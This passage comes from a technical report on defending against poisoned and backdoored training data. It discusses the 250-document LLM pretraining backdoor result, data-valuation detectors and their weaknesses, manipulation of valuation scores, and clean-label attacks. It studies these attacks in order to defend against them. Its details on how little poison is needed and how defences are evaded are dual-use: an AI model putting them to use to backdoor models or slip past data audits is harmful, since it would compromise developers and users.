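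The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, even after increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If this holds generally, a detector with a fixed false alarm rate becomes less precise as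 datasets grow, because false alarms increase while the attacker doesn't need to add more poison.

The study shows that a small amount of poison can be enough for one attack, which makes a model produce gibberish. This is a narrow behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers also leave open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poison. Each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, so a simple filter for unnatural text might well have caught these documents.

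### An untrusted validation set

Data Shapley, KNN-Shapley and LAVA score training data against a validation set that the defender trusts. If that set comes from the same web pages or suppliers as the training data, it may be poisoned too.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how much contamination of a trusted set harms five defences:

| Defence | Measure | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
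|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Share of poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

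None of these defences computes data values, and they use their trusted sets in different ways, so their numbers do not carry over to Data Shapley. But a contaminated validation set could mislead Data Shapley too. Suppose five of the lender's 100 validation applicants come from branch 77 and have the false label "repaid". A backdoored model predicts "repaid" for these five, which adds five percentage points to its measured accuracy. Divided among 100 poisoned rows, that is about 0.05 points each, enough to cancel the value of −0.05 that row 4 had in the earlier calculation. With more such applicants, the poisoned rows would look helpful.

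*Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) describes a similar effect with handwritten digits. One data owner supplied adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier. The researchers expected that owner's data to become more valuable as they added such images to the validation set. This can be desirable if the buyer wants a model that resists adversarial images, but it also shows that whoever influences the validation set influences which training data is rated as valuable.

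Ordinary noise can distort the values as well. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of validation examples and recomputed the KNN-Shapley values of the training data. The values moved closer to zero, and fewer were positive. Noise changes which training examples are nearest to a validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, the new neighbours have mixed labels, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Far from the boundary, the positive contributions are less concentrated, and fewer training examples end up with a positive total.

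If every value shrank by the same factor, the defender would still inspect the examples in the same order. Shen and colleagues report the spread of the values and how many are above zero, but not how many bad examples the ranking finds. Their results therefore matter most to a defender who deletes every example with a value below zero, a cutoff that was already unreliable.

They propose a correction that treats validation examples near a boundary ($B$) separately from the others ($N$):

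$$\tilde s_i=\lambda\big[\mu_B+\alpha_B(s_i^B-\mu_B)\big]+(1-\lambda)\big[\mu_N+\alpha_N(s_i^N-\mu_N)\big]+b$$

Here $s_i^B$ and $s_i^N$ are the average contributions of training example $i$ to each group, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_N$ are the averages over all training examples, and $\lambda$ is the share of validation examples near a boundary. The factors $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_N$ restore the spread that the values had before the noise, and $b$ restores the share that were positive. On six real datasets, the correction brought both statistics much closer to their original levels. But $\alpha_B$, $\alpha_N$ and $b$ come from values computed on the clean validation set, and a defender who had those values would not need the correction.

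### A proxy that never learns the backdoor

Nobody can retrain a large language model thousands of times to value its training documents, so a defender might instead train a smaller proxy model on a sample of the data and assume that the values it gives carry over to the large model.

The 250-document study suggests why valuing data with a proxy model trained on a sample could fail. A random 1% of the corpus would contain two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, and a 40% sample would contain about 100, which was too few to install the backdoor in the study. If the proxy hasn't learned the backdoor, its data values can't identify the poisoned documents or the cells that contain the trigger. This evidence is indirect because Souly and colleagues did not compute data values.

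Data Banzhaf has the same problem even without a proxy, because it depends mostly on random halves of the data. Each half would contain about 125 poisoned documents, which is between the number that failed and the number that worked.

Shrinking the model is safer than shrinking the dataset. The 600-million-parameter models learned the backdoor from 250 documents, and training one of them on the same text as the 13-billion-parameter model would take roughly 5% of the computation. However, the small models in the study were trained on at most about 24 billion tokens, compared with 260 billion for the largest, so it is not certain they would still learn the backdoor from the full corpus.

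### Noise and cost

A poisoned example may have a slightly negative value that is too small to measure. Suppose row 4's true value is −0.05 percentage points, but randomness in training makes each measured contribution vary by about 0.5 points. The standard error of the average over $N$ random orders is $0.5/\sqrt N$. Reducing that error to half the size of the value takes 400 orders. If the true value is ten times smaller, it takes 40,000.

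Noise in separate random estimates can hide a small difference between two utilities, especially when the subsets are large. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by adding each of two examples to the same random subset and comparing the results. Leave-one-out is particularly unstable. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) measured how much a data provider gains by dividing its data among three accounts. The provider received 1.60 times its honest payment with Shapley values (standard error 0.02 over 50 runs) and 0.41 times with leave-one-out (standard error 0.36).

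Cost then limits how far a defender can reduce the noise. According to Lee and colleagues, the best existing methods for estimating every example's Shapley value need a number of utility evaluations that grows as

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

for $n$ examples, an error of at most $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of $\delta$. Each evaluation normally means training a model. Even one model per document would mean 100 million models for the illustrative corpus.

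Methods that avoid retraining are much more practical. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reported for gradient similarity, processing 100 million examples would take about four and a half days on eight processors. However, they used fine-tuning examples, and web documents can be much longer. The defender would also still need a bad output to trace back to the training data.

### Contributors who distort their scores

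Contributors who are paid according to the value of their data have a reason to manipulate that value. The same manipulation could raise the value of poisoned data and so hide it from a defender who inspects the lowest values first.

A provider can gain by submitting the same data under several names. Burnat and Davidson give an example with two providers, A and B, whose data is worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs both accounts as well as B, each of the three gets 1/3 and A receives 2/3 in total. In their main experiment, with eight providers and an artificial classification task, a provider that combined splitting with duplicated examples received 1.74 times what it would have been paid for submitting honestly. Splitting alone doesn't necessarily hide anything from an inspector, since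 each of A's accounts has a lower value than the original. Duplicates are more useful for hiding bad data, because copies of a mislabelled row can raise its out-of-bag score.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that train a model together without showing each other their data. The server has to retrain the model on many subsets to compute the values, and a dishonest company can misreport its data during this retraining. In their experiments, this raised the company's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. Shapley values add up to a fixed total, so the honest companies' values fall. A server that keeps the highest-valued data for the next round could then keep the dishonest company's data and drop honest companies' data.

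Contributors can also alter the data itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang and Deng, 2024) reports two attacks that raised payments in tests on image classification and text generation, one by at least 200% and the other by 185% to 643%. The second attack works because many attribution methods tend to treat unusual examples as influential.

The person who trains the model may also be dishonest. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained simple classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, then altered each classifier to change the influence scores. They moved a randomly chosen training image to the top of the ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the dataset, while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. When they accepted larger losses, the best success rate was 94%. They also proved that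 some examples cannot be moved this way, whatever the model. Such manipulation matters to a defender who relies on a supplier's model for the scores, but much less to one who trains the model in-house.

These experiments measured payments or rankings. None tested whether a backdoored example escaped detection, so the threat to poison detection is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

### What the remedies protect

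Researchers have proposed several ways to make manipulation unprofitable. The three-example calculation from the start of the report shows how two of them work. Examples $a$ and $b$ were identical, and $c$ was mislabelled. Suppose one contributor owns both $a$ and $b$. If the contributor submits them as one group, the usual group Shapley value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.30+0.24\big)=0.27$$

If the contributor submits them under two names, they receive 0.14 each, or 0.28 in total. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. Their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, gives a group the sum of its members' individual values:

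$$\text{FGSV}(S_0)=\sum_{i\in S_0}\phi_i$$

The contributor now gets 0.28 either way, so splitting brings no gain. Copying still does, because $a$ alone would have earned 0.27.

The quotient semivalues of Burnat and Davidson deal with copies. Their method groups examples that appear to be duplicates or near-duplicates, keeps a representative of each group, and calculates a Shapley, Banzhaf or similar value for the group. In the example, $a$ and $b$ would become one item worth 0.27, however many copies the contributor made. The table shows payments in the main experiment as a multiple of the honest payment:

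| What the provider did | Ordinary Shapley | Quotient Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted data honestly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Duplicated examples and split | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Submitted wrong labels | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Grouping removes the profit from submitting duplicates but not from splitting different examples among accounts, because nothing in the data links those accounts. The operator would need other evidence, such as identity checks. Burnat and Davidson prove that no system can pay every account exactly its Shapley value and also make splitting unprofitable in every case.

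Grouping can also fail as a defence. When the researchers wrongly merged data from different providers at a rate of 40% and divided each group's payment equally, the dishonest provider received 2.46 times what it would have earned honestly, which was more than it received with no defence. The right similarity threshold depended on the data. Strict thresholds worked for CIFAR-10 images, but a threshold of 0.95 or higher missed near-duplicates in news articles.

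Both remedies protect payments but don't detect poisoned data. Grouping didn't change what the provider with wrong labels was paid, and a group of backdoored examples with values near zero also has a faithful group value near zero. The quotient method's guarantees cover only payments, so duplicates can still influence the final model if the operator trains it on everything submitted.

Truth-Shapley, the remedy proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is meant for choosing data as well as dividing rewards. It makes honest reporting a company's best strategy during valuation, but a company can report its dataset honestly even when that dataset is poisoned.

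### Tests that make defences look better

Most evidence for backdoor defences comes from a narrow range of tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on these defences. Over 73% used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet. The newest of the five most frequently tested attacks dated from 2021, and most of the five used false labels and visible triggers.

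Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they counted considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. Their introduction contradicts this count by saying that researchers almost never do so. The other papers show at most how a defence performs against an attacker who doesn't react to it. This matters for data values because adding more poisoned examples with the same trigger can be enough to get past a defender who checks low out-of-bag scores.

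Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. Defences usually have thresholds and other settings that their designers chose by experiment, with no clear rule for choosing them on new data, so the review used the default settings. On ImageNet, Meta-Sift, the defence by Zeng and colleagues, kept attack success at or below 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller pictures in 100 classes, the same defence left average accuracy at 12.6% even when there was no poison. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 68% of the time. Another defence, PDB, did well on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but failed on ImageNet. Some defences could probably do better with careful tuning, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, but a defender who has never seen the attack has no obvious way to tune them.

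Measuring only attack success can also hide a failure. On CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poison, the AIBD defence reduced average attack success to 0%, but clean accuracy was only 3.5%, so the model was useless. Fewer than half of the reviewed papers reported clean accuracy.

The result of a single run can also be unreliable. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Three defences failed to finish some runs within ten hours, and the successful experiments took over 170 days of computing in total. Few papers report running times, so a defender often can't tell in advance whether they have enough computing time to use a method.

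None of the defences in these experiments computes data values, but Sun and colleagues' evidence for cell values has some of the same weaknesses because it also comes from tests with visible triggers, false labels and small images.

### Clean-label attacks

*LAVA* (2023), which introduced the valuation method of the same name, includes tests on ordinary backdoors and on a clean-label attack without a trigger. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the 20% of examples that LAVA ranked most suspect contained at least 80% of the poison. LAVA and a version of TracIn did much better than the other valuation methods.

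This is surprising because, in Sun and colleagues' tables, LAVA was barely better than chance at finding flipped labels. The paper's explanation is that a poisoned image is far from the real examples of its labelled class, but a mislabelled example without a trigger should be just as far away. The difference may come from the data or the size of the validation set. The LAVA tests used 10,000 trusted examples, compared with 100 in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues.

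The clean-label test used a feature-collision attack aimed at one picture of a cat. The attack blended that picture into 50 photographs of frogs, 0.1% of the training set, and kept the label "frog". LAVA can detect these images because the cat's features make them less like other frogs. A clean-label backdoor with a small patch in one corner would change each image much less and could be harder to detect. False alarms would also be a burden, since a defender who inspected 20% of a 50,000-image dataset and found all 50 poisoned images would also have inspected 9,950 clean ones, a precision of only 0.5%.

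An attacker can do harm without adding a false value. *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (2024) examines an attacker who withholds selected entries so that a model fitted after the usual repairs for missing data gives a misleading result. The researchers tried KNN-Shapley and LAVA as defences. They knew of no valuation method designed for incomplete tables, so they filled the gaps before computing the values. KNN-Shapley stopped one version of the attack on a table of Californian housing data, but only after they discarded 30% of the repaired data.

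Detectors built for backdoors have had mixed results. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, three methods that look for backdoors in finished models missed successful attacks with Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-100, the most usable defence against Narcissus reduced attack success to about 22% and left accuracy at about 53%. But Telltale found 96% of the Narcissus images in CIFAR-10, and the strongest-feature method disarmed all four clean-label attacks in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. Clean-label poison can therefore be found, although the best evidence comes from methods other than data valuation.

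Finding a poisoned example may still not be enough if a person has to confirm each suspect. Zeng and colleagues asked people to pick out clean images from a poisoned dataset. The participants were good at spotting false labels, but did little better than chance when an attack changed only the image. On a detection curve, a poisoned example counts as found once the inspector reaches it. But in a clean-label attack, the inspector may see a correct label and leave the example in the training set.
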